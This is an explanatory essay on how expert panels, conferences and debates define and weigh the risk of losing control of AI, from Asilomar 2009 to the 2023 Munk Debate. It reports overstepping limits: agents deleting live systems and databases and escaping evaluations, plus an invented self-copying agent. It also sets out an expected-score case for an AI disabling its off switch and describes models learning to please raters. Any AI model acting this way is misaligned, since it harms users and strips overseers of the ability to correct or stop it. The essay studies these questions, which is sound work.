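# How expert meetings frame the risk of losing control of AI, and why experts disagree

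## What "loss of control" means and how expert meetings reach findings

In discussions of artificial intelligence, loss of control is the possibility that one or more AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry early in the history of computing. Since 2009, researchers, company staff and government officials have met repeatedly to judge how seriously to take it, and they still disagree. Some consider human extinction a plausible outcome. Others think that AI systems will never have the abilities needed to cause it, or that people would notice the danger in time.

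That disagreement is partly about the future of the technology and partly about what "loss of control" means. Gruetzemacher (2026) says in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that the field has not yet agreed on a definition. One researcher, who wrote *Engineering a Safer World* and modelled the risk for the UK government's AI Security Institute in 2024, finds the concept "quite slippery".

### Misuse, malfunction and present harms

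The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use, or misuse, is harm done by people who deliberately use AI as a tool, for example in a cyberattack. Loss of control falls under malfunctions because usually nobody intends it. The two categories overlap slightly, since Bengio and colleagues accept that one route to loss of control is a person instructing a system to escape supervision, whether out of malice or because they believe AI systems should be unsupervised.

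Ordinary malfunctions are already common. A chatbot that invents a legal precedent may embarrass the lawyer who asked for it, but she can stop using the chatbot. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "loss of control" for much more capable systems that undermine people's ability to oversee them. Some cases are harder to classify. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that was given a routine bug to fix in December 2025. The agent chose to delete and rebuild the whole live system as the most efficient solution, and the service went down for 13 hours. This was a malfunction by the definition above, because people restored the service, but Bollinger and colleagues treat it as an example of how loss of control could begin.

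Present harms are the harms AI already causes, such as discrimination (usually called "bias"), loss of privacy and unreliable decisions. They differ from loss of control mainly in that researchers can count cases of them, whereas claims about loss of control must rest on experiments and theory. The 2025 edition of the safety report covered bias and privacy. The 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks that arise at the frontier and left those subjects to other bodies.

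"Frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. An AI agent is a system that plans and acts over many steps with little human direction, for instance by creating files, using websites or delegating work to other agents.

An AI system is misaligned when it pursues goals that its developers or users did not intend. In one harmless demonstration, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Misalignment is a possible cause of loss of control, though nobody lost control in this case. People who expect misalignment to lead to loss of control often rely on instrumental convergence, the claim that capable systems with very different goals will have the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on and gaining resources.

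An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. It also differs from loss of control because, as Gruetzemacher points out, even a system nobody could ever bring under control would not always cause extinction or catastrophe.

### Four definitions

Bengio and colleagues set two conditions for loss of control. AI systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". The second condition matters more, and Gruetzemacher bases a scheme for emergency planning on its distinction between extremely costly and impossible recovery. In that scheme, governments need plans to contain and then eliminate the system if recovery is extremely costly, but only earlier preparation helps if recovery is impossible. The summary and glossary of the same safety report give a different second condition,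 "no clear path to regaining control", which is the wording of the 2025 edition.

Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) also use that older phrase in *Singapore Consensus*, a set of research priorities from an international conference, and say it covers two kinds of case. In active loss of control, AI systems undermine human control, and in the passive kind, people hand over decisions until they can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues recognise both kinds, but their chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, and they discuss some passive cases under human autonomy. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Singapore AISI, 2026), a new edition from the country's AI safety institute, again has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk.

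Some researchers take passive loss of control seriously. In *Who Can Say No?*, McKee (2026) argues that organisations give control away "one delegation at a time" because they put nobody in a position to refuse. He takes control to mean having someone who can spot a serious problem, contest the decision, halt the system and undo what was done, and who stands to lose if they don't act. Bollinger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners and report a similar drift, in which operators check agents' output less as the agents prove useful, and hand over authority they never meant to give.

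In the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) describe loss of control as a hypothetical state in which a system has departed so far from its authorised limits that the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. Their definition sets no minimum for how long the state lasts or how hard it is to end. They also give a scale of warning levels, from 0 for normal operation to 5 for a breakdown that corrective measures fail to stop.

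Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the safety organisation Apollo Research, looked for one agreed definition, failed to find it, and turned to the disasters that other writers describe. From 130 works they drew 40 scenarios of loss of control, of which 12 were concrete enough to price. They then distinguished three grades by severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm):

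- **Deviation:** some harm or inconvenience, easy to contain.
- **Bounded loss of control:** great damage, which people can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. Eight of the 12 scenarios fall here, including one in which an AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure until people pull the systems offline.
- **Strict loss of control:** maximal and permanent harm. The other four scenarios fall here, and all four end in human extinction.

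Stix and colleagues include deviations on their scale but do not count them as loss of control. Their threshold for loss of control is about $1.4 billion in damage. They started from a 2011 US government risk assessment, which treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it caused at least $1 billion in losses, and adjusted that figure for inflation. The same assessment used $100 million for earthquakes and for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure, so starting from that figure would have made their threshold a tenth as high.

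An event's score on either axis is 100 × log₁₀(loss in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), where $5.5 × 10¹⁴ is roughly the loss they assign to extinction. The $1.4 billion line therefore scores 62. But they had no separate measure of persistence and entered the same dollar estimate on both axes, so their graph has one dimension rather than two. They argue that using the same estimate is close enough for their 12 scenarios, and it may be.

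### An invented incident

Suppose a retailer sets an agent to check its suppliers' invoices. The agent abandons the task, uses a stored password to rent servers from an outside hosting firm, starts a copy of itself there and begins doing something nobody asked for. Two days later, an engineer notices the bill and telephones the hosting firm, which deletes the agent completely. The episode costs the retailer $50,000. This scenario is no longer far-fetched. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) describes agents that broke out of evaluations and reached real systems in the summer of 2026.

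This is not loss of control under Bengio and colleagues' two conditions. The agent ran outside anyone's control for two days, but a telephone call was enough to regain control.

Under the Singapore wording, whether the incident counts as loss of control depends on when one asks. On Tuesday, an engineer who had found the agent missing and had no idea where it was running would have seen no clear path to regaining control, but by Wednesday there was one. Looking back on the incident suggests it does not count, though the wording doesn't require anyone to judge in hindsight. Stix and colleagues notice that the wording also leaves open whether control is lost when recovery is possible but extremely difficult.

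The incident qualifies as loss of control under the Institute for Security and Technology's definition, at least on the natural reading, because the agent had left its authorised limits and the retailer could not constrain it for two days. An operator who does not know that a system is outside its limits cannot do much about it, so it seems too generous to say that the retailer was able to constrain the agent all along and lacked only the knowledge.

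The same facts rate as less serious on the institute's warning scale, where a single incident in live use belongs at level 2. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Verma explains that the step from level 3 to level 4 depends on whether anyone can still reverse the situation, and here the engineer could. The case would look worse if the agent had hidden what it did, because strategic concealment is one of the marks of level 4.

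Stix and colleagues class the case as a deviation rather than loss of control, because a loss of $50,000 scores about 32 on their scale, far below 62. They also class two real events as deviations. In one, a coding system deleted a company's database after its users told it to change nothing. In the other, OpenAI's agent Operator made a purchase when its user asked only for the cheapest option.

If the agent instead does no damage beyond using some idle computing power, but nobody ever manages to remove it, Bengio and colleagues' second condition now holds, because regaining control is impossible. The case still counts as a deviation on the dollar scale, although Stix and colleagues describe deviations as easy to contain. The definitions measure different things, so they can't simply be ranked from strict to lenient, and a change in the facts can reverse which of two definitions a case meets.

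Other definitions set the bar lower. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI refers to humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and a US Senate bill of 2025 lists behaviour contrary to instructions among its criteria. Read literally, both would cover the retailer's agent from Monday morning. Stix and colleagues dispute that reading of the European code because the code also requires a significant impact on the Union's market. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) opens with a looser description than theirs, in which humans no longer have control over an AI system and its impacts. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) sets the bar lower still, requiring only that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer a system's behaviour.

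Two experts on a panel could therefore agree about the servers, the two days and the $50,000 in the retailer's case, but disagree about whether an AI system has ever escaped human control. An expert using the institute's definition would say yes, and one using Bengio and colleagues' definition would say no. More evidence about the incident would not settle the disagreement. If the chair then asked how probable loss of control is within ten years, the first might say it is nearly certain and the second that it is remote. Averaging their answers would not produce a meaningful forecast, because they would be estimating the probability of different events.

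Something close to this happened in February 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems lacked the capabilities to pose the risk. In the institute's interview that month, Tkeshelashvili described loss of control as a "gradual erosion of human oversight that's already happening". Both had in mind laboratory experiments in which models deceived people or disabled safeguards. They may well disagree about what those experiments imply about the future, but the two statements alone do not show that they do.

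### What each kind of meeting can show

When an expert meeting produces a chair's summary, the host writes it on their own authority, and the participants neither vote on it nor sign it. The summary shows which subjects came up and what the host thought worth recording, but it does not reliably show how many participants held a view.

Unattributed workshop notes have a similar weakness. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, held a closed workshop on 20 October 2022 under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not who said it. According to the notes, participants agreed that AI could produce critical and even existential risks, and that these merit governments' attention. The notes don't give a count of how many agreed, but they list those present: nine OECD staff and eleven outside experts, several of them from Anthropic,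 DeepMind and OpenAI. According to a line beneath the list, the discussion drew on experts focused on long-term risks, so their agreement is weak evidence of what experts in general think.

The following year the OECD tried to measure disagreement directly. Before a meeting in September 2023, its staff asked a standing expert group to score 131 possible risks, benefits and solutions from 0 to 10, once for importance and once for how much governments could do about them. They also calculated the variance of each item's scores. High variance shows that experts disagree, but not why. As the example of the retailer's agent suggests, two people may give an item a 9 and a 3 because they picture different events. Some members also warned that people's tendency to favour what they already know could distort the scores, and gave AI safety as an example.

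The notes of the discussion itself still attribute views to "one expert" and "another expert". One wanted to debate AI's broad effects on society before narrower questions of AI safety, and another replied that safety work is a step towards giving governments the capacity to regulate. Readers can't tell from this how many others in the room shared either view.

Members of the group proposed asking the same people again later to see whether they had changed their minds. A Delphi study does this by design. Experts answer a survey anonymously over several rounds, see one another's reasons and may revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the influence of reputation, and the later rounds show how much experts still disagree after seeing each other's reasons. Convergence is weaker evidence of real agreement than it seems, because people also move towards the majority view, and a vaguely worded item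 stays vague in every round.

Another proposal was to debate disputed points until everyone accepted a description of the disagreement as fair. An adversarial collaboration goes further, in that people on opposing sides design or carry out a study together to find out why they disagree. They look for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's view of the main dispute. This format is the best suited to distinguishing disagreements about words from disagreements about facts. But it usually involves few people, and those willing to work with their opponents may not be typical of either side.

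Writers of a joint report have to settle on wording they can all accept. The report is therefore good evidence of what they agree on, but on other points it often records only that experts differ, without showing how far apart they are. Even the points of agreement should be read with caution. The 2026 safety report carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of its chair or any individual contributor, and Song and colleagues do not claim that their definitions are better than anyone else's.

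In a crisis exercise, players respond to an invented emergency as it unfolds. The Institute for Security and Technology ran two to test its working group's impression that policymakers knew little about loss of control, and concluded that the impression was correct. Exercises are good at exposing gaps such as a missing legal power or an official who does not know whom to call. They give no evidence of how likely the emergency is, because the organisers chose it in advance.

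## The 2009 Asilomar study and the 2015 Puerto Rico conference

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, ran the first of these studies. Its president at the time, the Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz, set up the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist. Horvitz said in The New York Times article *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) that the field would have had to make some statement sooner or later, because people worried about intelligent machines were becoming so vocal.

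AAAI asked the panel to respond to concerns about "loss of human control of computer-based intelligences" and to examine economic, legal and ethical questions. The panel had 25 members, nearly all of them AI researchers, and none came from the organisations that were warning about superintelligent machines. After several months of emails and calls, 19 of them met at the Asilomar conference centre in California on 21 and 22 February 2009.

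The panel worked in three subgroups. David McAllester chaired the one on "pace, concerns, control", which dealt with long-term fears. The second covered near-term problems, including privacy and the possibility that criminals or hostile governments would use AI to build malware that studies its victims. The third considered law and ethics, such as who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake. The panel therefore treated misuse as a practical near-term problem and loss of control as a popular fear that experts ought to assess.

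### A sceptical interim report

In August 2009, the chairs published a short interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009). It described the panel's "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves, and about "the large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". A final report was to follow, but AAAI's page on the study has nothing later than the interim one.

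The report gives few reasons for this verdict. The first subgroup wanted the public to hear "the rationale for the overall comfort of scientists", but the report never explains that rationale. It comes closest when it compares AI with molecular biology in 1975, when biologists met at Asilomar to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. The biologists had only just learned to modify genetic material, and some of their experiments were on hold. AI, by contrast, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", slow enough to disappoint many of the people working on it. Horvitz and Selman also associated the alarm with futurists, novelists and film-makers. These are reasons not to hurry, but they don't show that people could control a very capable system if someone built one.

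Horvitz and another panel member, Tom Dietterich, offered a technical reason six years later in *Rise of Concerns About AI* (2015). They argued that an intelligence explosion conflicts with what computer scientists understand about the limits that computational complexity places on algorithms for learning and reasoning. Presumably they meant that the difficulty of many problems grows so quickly with their size that even a much cleverer machine would soon gain little. Dietterich and Horvitz admitted that nobody had explored this formally, and that self-improvement might still produce large jumps in ability. They also noted that an autonomous system with access to weapons or financial markets "would not need to be particularly intelligent to pose risks". If so, doubts about an intelligence explosion are only part of the case for ruling out loss of control.

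Despite its scepticism, the 2009 panel recommended more research. Members agreed that methods for understanding and verifying the range of behaviours a complex system might show would be valuable. Some also wanted work to define "intelligence explosion" better and distinguish its possible forms, even though the panel had already judged such an event unlikely. The first subgroup nonetheless suggested telling the public that radical outcomes were improbable and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". Tom Mitchell, a panel member and machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, told the newspaper that the meeting had made him want to speak out, particularly about one such challenge, the collection of personal data.

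The interim report probably made the panel sound more united than it was. Its phrase "overall skepticism" does not show how many members were sceptical. McAllester later told a correspondent that many people had supported the report's wording, but that he personally would not dismiss an AI chain reaction within the next few decades. Horvitz (2016) summarised the panel's finding on superintelligence as "differences on concerns" in his slides, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*.

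### What changed between the meetings

At a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, Selman gave his own account of the years since the 2009 study. He said in *Intelligence Explosion* that the general feeling in 2009 had been that AI needed careful study but no urgent action. By 2015, he said, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating.

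His main reason was that machine perception had begun to work. For decades, researchers had built planning and reasoning programs on the assumption that something else would supply information about the programs' surroundings. Now systems were starting to see and hear, so those older methods could operate in the real world. Much of the improvement came from deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Its core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but needed several orders of magnitude more computing power and data. Selman added that the field had not predicted this advance, and that many researchers had moved away from neural networks. This weakens the 2009 report's reassurance based on slow progress, because experts had failed to foresee when progress would speed up.

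The other change was *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. Conn (2015) wrote in *The AI Wars* that few AI researchers worried about safety at the start of 2015, and listed the book's growing popularity among the events that changed this. She and Selman seem to disagree about how many researchers were already concerned, but neither gives a count.

The central worry about control in Bostrom's book was older than the 2009 panel, and the book did more to spread the argument than to originate it. Stephen Omohundro had presented a version of instrumental convergence in a 2007 talk, but the panel's interim report does not mention the idea.

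AI researchers had also begun to discuss the subject at their own events. *IJCAI 2013 Panel* (Bryson, 2013) describes a session called "What If We Succeed?" at a major AI conference. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell chaired it, and the speakers included Sebastian Thrun from the 2009 panel and Anders Sandberg from Bostrom's institute. The following year Horvitz founded a century-long programme of AI studies at Stanford University. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) proposed 18 topics for the programme, including "Loss of control of AI systems". Horvitz hoped research would either show that the feared outcomes were infeasible or suggest how to make them less likely. He also asked whether premature anxiety about losing control might hold back valuable AI research.

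### The Puerto Rico conference

The Future of Life Institute, a new organisation concerned with large-scale risks from technology, held its conference in San Juan from 2 to 5 January 2015. *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (Future of Life Institute, 2015) lists an organising committee of 11, including Horvitz, Selman, Russell and the three founders of the AI company DeepMind. Ó hÉigeartaigh (2015), in *The Future of Artificial Intelligence*, says the institute and Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype, funded the conference. Tallinn had co-founded both the institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, which helped organise the conference. The organisers kept journalists out and applied the Chatham House Rule, so the public record consists mainly of the programme, the slides and the documents that followed.

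The guest list was much broader than the AAAI panel. The Future of Life Institute's *The Future of AI* (2015) has biographies of 77 participants, including economists, lawyers, philosophers, investors and company executives. About 20 belonged to four organisations that study extreme risks: the Future of Life Institute, the Cambridge centre, Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Five had served on the 2009 panel: Selman, Dietterich, Mitchell, Margaret Boden and David Parkes. Horvitz helped organise the conference but has no biography in the document.

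One three-hour session was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" Its speakers were Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk, and the discussion panel included Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist who popularised the idea of a technological singularity. In 2009 the AAAI panel had been supposed to assess Vinge's writings, among other things. The other sessions covered jobs, the route to human-level AI, and law and ethics, so the programme still included nearer-term problems as well as loss of control.

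The open letter from the conference, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), was mild. It calls for research to make increasingly capable AI systems robust and beneficial, and says that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It mentions neither loss of control nor human extinction, so even someone who thought catastrophe almost impossible could have signed it comfortably. More than 8,000 people signed, including eight of the 25 members of the 2009 panel.

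### Control becomes a research heading

The letter came with a longer research agenda, and this is where control appears. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, divided the work of making AI robust into four parts:

- **Verification:** proving that a system satisfies its formal requirements.
- **Validity:** making sure that a system which meets those requirements does not behave badly anyway.
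- **Security:** preventing unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- **Control:** keeping meaningful human control once the system is running, or in their words, "OK, I built the system wrong, can I fix it?"

A verification proof shows that if a system's environment satisfies certain assumptions, its behaviour will satisfy certain requirements. The proof can be correct and still fail to protect anyone, because the assumptions are false or the requirements are wrong. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. It can do this by repeatedly emptying its container onto the floor and cleaning up the same dirt. The designers should have asked for a clean floor. Keeping control of a system matters because designers will sometimes make mistakes like this and need to correct them afterwards.

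The agenda uses "control" for two different problems. In the short term, it means arrangements such as handing control of a self-driving car back to its driver. The second AAAI subgroup had already recommended research on making such transitions smooth. In the long term, the problem is instrumental convergence, which would give a system a reason to resist being switched off or given another task. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark proposed research on "corrigible" systems, which would not resist such changes, and on the conditions under which a system would try to acquire resources. They also suggested secure "containers" for systems whose behaviour nobody could yet trust, though they listed these under security rather than control.

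"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" argued that the probability of superhuman AI only had to be more than negligible to justify a modest amount of research, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. It did not claim that superhuman AI was likely. It also warned against confidently dismissing the possibility, citing the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who called nuclear energy "moonshine" in 1933. The insurance comparison is reasonable but limited, because insurers know roughly how often houses burn down and nobody had comparable figures for AI. The Rutherford example is also selective, because AI researchers had often been too optimistic about their own field, as the 2009 report acknowledged.

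The Cambridge centre CSER (2015) announced on 15 January that Musk had given $10 million for research grants after attending the conference, and that most of the money would go to technical AI research.

### How much the guest lists explain

The two meetings answered different questions. The AAAI panel judged whether large-scale loss of control was a realistic prospect, whereas the conference documents set out which research would be worth doing in case it was. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, made the second approach explicit in *Let's Get Prepared!* (Tegmark, 2015), where he wrote that the most interesting question about AI "isn't what we think about it, but what we do about it". The two answers are compatible, and some people accepted both.

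The former panellists' signatures on the letter are poor evidence that they had changed their minds about the risk. Horvitz is the clearest case. In the month he signed, the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief* quoted him on the prospect of losing control of AI: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen." Dietterich signed too, and in October he and Horvitz still judged the risks "very small and far in the future", while urging computer scientists to study them. Selman reported a change of mood, which he attributed to technical progress, but even he found "no consensus on what should be done".

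The guest list had a clearer effect on the agenda. Daniel Dewey, one of its three drafters, worked at Bostrom's institute, and the long-term section on control relies heavily on Bostrom and Omohundro. When that section quotes the 2009 report, it keeps the panel's scepticism about an intelligence explosion but replaces its scepticism about large-scale loss of control with an ellipsis. The ellipsis may have been only a way to shorten the passage, but a reader of the section would not learn that the panel had doubted the risk under discussion.

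A later study is a rough check on whether deep learning alone would have changed the experts' verdict. Horvitz's Stanford programme recruited its first study panel in 2015, after deep learning had taken off. Five of the panel's 17 members had served on the AAAI panel, and none came from the four organisations concerned with extreme risks. According to Horvitz's 2016 slides, the group "found no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The comparison is imperfect, because Stanford had asked the panel to look only 15 years ahead and to concentrate on life in a typical North American city. But it suggests that technical progress had not been enough to alarm a panel similar to the 2009 one, and that a good deal of the difference between Asilomar and Puerto Rico came from who was invited and what they were asked.

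## The 2023 Munk Debate and the arguments on each side

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series on public affairs, set the two sides against each other in public, which neither the Asilomar panel nor the Puerto Rico conference had done. The debate took place in Toronto on 22 June 2023, less than seven months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The motion was "AI research and development poses an existential threat".

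Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for the motion. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, had won the Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, for his work on deep learning, and later chaired the International AI Safety Report. Tegmark, of the Future of Life Institute, had recently led a public call for a pause in AI development. Their opponents were Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute. Mitchell also thought that the subject distracts from present harms. She had argued this side before. CHAI's *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021) announces a podcast debate in which she opposed Russell on whether "the quest for true AI" is a great existential risk.

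Before the Toronto debate, 67% of the audience agreed with the motion and 33% disagreed. Afterwards, the figures were 64% and 36%. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) lists LeCun and Mitchell as the winners, because the side that gains votes wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

The result is weak evidence that anyone was persuaded. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, reports that the voting system broke down at the end and that the organisers collected the final votes by email. An early count was 61% to 39%. The number of people who replied is unknown. If only 500 did, chance differences in who answered could account for a three-point shift. At the start, 92% had said that the debate might change their minds. Few seem to have changed them, though people who switched in opposite directions would cancel out in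 the totals.

The motion also covered more than loss of control. In interviews recorded by the Canadian outlet The Hub before the debate, Tegmark described three ways AI could wipe people out, any of which could be a reason to vote for the motion. A system might relentlessly pursue a goal that conflicts with ours, which would be active loss of control. Companies and governments might hand over decisions because rivals who had done so were winning, which would be passive loss of control. Or someone might order an obedient system to kill as many people as possible, which would be misuse. Mitchell thought misuse was the only plausible scenario of this kind, and doubted that even misuse could be existential.

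The speakers' probabilities were also hard to compare. In von Wendt's table of their positions, Tegmark put the risk above 10%, LeCun compared it to the risk of an asteroid wiping us out, and Mitchell thought it negligible. The table originally gave Bengio a figure of 10% to 50%, but Bengio wrote in to say that this was an estimate for superhuman AI, not for catastrophe, and that it came from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

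### The case for concern

The argument for active loss of control, as Bengio and Tegmark made it, has four premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed human ability at the tasks that give people power, such as planning, persuasion and research.
2. The goals of those systems may differ from ours.
3. Because of instrumental convergence, systems with different goals would have reason to resist correction.
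4. A failure of control may allow no second try.

The conclusion is that AI development may lead to a permanent loss of control, and perhaps to extinction. Every premise is about what may happen, so the argument shows only that this outcome is possible until someone adds probabilities. It also leaves out a step, because a dangerous system can do harm only if people build and run it.

Premise 3 matters most to the question of control because, without it, a misaligned system is a faulty product that somebody can switch off. The argument for it is based on what a system needs to reach its goal, and doesn't assume that the system has feelings or instincts. Suppose a system's only goal is to finish a task worth 1 point, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected score is 0.9. If it can disable the switch for a penalty of 0.02, its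 expected score is 0.98. The same reasoning applies to almost any task. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

Bengio went further in his interview with The Hub, arguing that a system that must survive to reach its goal may also need to control its surroundings, including the people in them, and so might have reason to please or fool those people. His *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written two days after the debate, added that power, knowledge and greater intelligence would be useful for a vast number of goals.

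The calculation holds only if the system can foresee that someone may switch it off, its goal depends on what happens afterwards, and it has some way to interfere. If people were likely to notice the tampering and punish it, so that disabling the switch carried a penalty of 0.2, the system would do better to leave the switch alone. Instrumental convergence is a claim about incentives, and whether a system acts on them depends on what it can do without being stopped or punished, which is why premise 1 has to come first.

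### Premise 1: exceeding human ability

Mitchell was the only speaker who denied that this premise would hold in the foreseeable future. She told The Hub that people act on the world from infancy to find out how it works, and that much of what they learn about objects and other people never appears in text. A language model learns passively from text, so she did not think it could have the same kind of knowledge.

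Mitchell also thought that journalists exaggerated what models did by themselves. The New York Times had reported that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, hired a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a test that websites use to keep out bots) and lied to him. Mitchell found that the model could not access the web, and that a person had guided it with prompts, suggested using a hired worker, and typed everything in.

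Bengio agreed that the models of 2023 lacked something important, mainly deliberate reasoning, planning and the ability to recognize when they might be wrong, but argued that nobody could be confident the gap would last. He said that brains are biological machines and that he knew of no evidence that people could not build a machine at least as intelligent. He had once expected superhuman AI in 20 to 100 years, but ChatGPT and GPT-4 led him to a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 20 years. He added that a system could be dangerous without outperforming people at everything, because one that was good with language but useless at robotics could still pay or persuade people to act for it.

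Events since then have favoured Bengio here. AI systems have outperformed specialists at a growing range of intellectual work, and companies now run agents, including the one that deleted a live system at AWS. People still give these agents their tasks, so Mitchell could fairly say that the agents have no desires. But she also described AI systems as "tools that we use", which fits the AWS case less well, because the engineers were not using their agent to take down the service.

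Another objection to premise 1 is that computing power is scarce. Advanced chips are expensive, few companies can make them, and a system needs hardware to improve or copy itself. LeCun told The Hub that exponential growth in computing levels off when it meets physical limits, such as limits in chip manufacture, though it had already lasted longer than expected.

Scarce computing power and energy would slow down a system that tried to expand, and people could guard those resources. But scarcity is a poor reason to expect AI to stay below human ability, since a human brain runs on about 20 watts. In the scenario that most concerns Bengio, someone finds an algorithmic improvement, applies it with the computing power that companies already have, and produces a system far more intelligent than any before it. Training a model also takes much more computing power than running one copy of it, so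 anyone with enough to train such a system could probably run a great many copies.

It has become hard to deny that AI systems may exceed human ability, but how fast they will improve and how large their advantage will become are still open questions.

### Premise 2: different goals

Mitchell also argued that a truly intelligent machine would not pursue a foolish goal. Suppose people ask a system to stop climate change, and it decides that the most effective method is to get rid of people. In Mitchell's view, a system that misread the request so badly would not be intelligent. She had made the same point against Russell. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, she held that a truly intelligent machine would understand what we mean even when our instructions are incomplete.

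This is partly a claim about the word "intelligent". If the word applies only to systems that do what people mean, then no intelligent system can have a foolish goal. But we can't conclude anything about safety from that definition, because a system that was extremely good at strategy, hacking and persuasion would be just as dangerous if we called it something else.

Bengio accepts that a very capable system might understand us but denies that it would therefore do as we wish. Companies often find loopholes in laws, and presumably many of them know what the law was for. His reply draws on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any goal. The thesis is probably true, but as one commenter on von Wendt's post objected, it concerns only what is possible. It gives no reason to think that developers who are trying to avoid bad goals will build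 systems that have them.

Developers train an AI system by rewarding it for something they can measure, and the harder the system optimises the measure, the further it may drift from what they wanted. The agent that ignored the moved coin is a simple example. In Bengio's more practical example, developers train language models on human ratings, and the models learn to please the raters, "not necessarily tell the truth". These mismatches are mild so far, but Bengio expects the same small mismatch to do more damage as the difference in power between AI and people grows.

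LeCun responded by proposing a different design for AI systems. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) describes the argument he made in a later podcast interview. He favours "objective-driven" systems with explicit guardrails, such as a requirement to obey humans, and says that nobody can control language models this way. Speaking to The Hub about this proposal, he had said, "we haven't built. So we don't know if it works." A moment later he said he had a solution and wasn't worried.

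LeCun also told the interviewer that existing language models were "intrinsically unsafe", and that they would still be unsafe if developers scaled them up to human level, which he did not believe was possible. He bet that language models would disappear within five years, by mid-2028, but in late 2026 companies were still building their agents on them. LeCun and Bengio agree more than the debate suggested. Neither trusts the existing method, but they disagree about whether it will produce the first very capable systems. If it does, LeCun's own view implies that premise 2 is a serious problem.

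### Premise 3: resisting correction

LeCun argued that AI systems would have no drive to dominate because evolution did not make them. He told The Hub that humans, baboons and chimpanzees have this drive because they are social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans have no desire to dominate anybody. He also argued that the smartest people are generally not the ones who want to lead, and that engineers would build machines "to be subservient to us".

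All of this may be true, but it doesn't address the argument in the coffee example. The system there has no wish to rule anyone, or even to live. It disables its off switch because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. Engineers do choose a system's goals, at least in part, but most of the goals they might choose would give it the same reason to resist. Bengio adds that sub-goals can emerge without anyone programming them. LeCun would have a stronger argument if he said that engineers can choose one of the few goals that don't create this reason, or build systems with no goals.

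Bengio is "quite confident" that people could build superhuman systems that only answer questions and have no plans of their own. But it is easy to write a program that prompts such a system for a way to reach some goal and then carries out the answer, as Auto-GPT did with ChatGPT in 2023. A safe design therefore protects people only if everyone who could do harm uses it.

Joshua Gans, an economist in the audience, thought all four speakers were too superficial. In *Why I am not worried about Superintelligent machines killing us all*, he argues that a machine trying to make itself more intelligent would face its own control problem, because the improved version might compete with it. It might therefore stop, or proceed slowly while it looked for a solution. This seems a good reason to doubt a very rapid takeoff, though it would not apply to a machine that gathered money and computing power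 without changing its own design.

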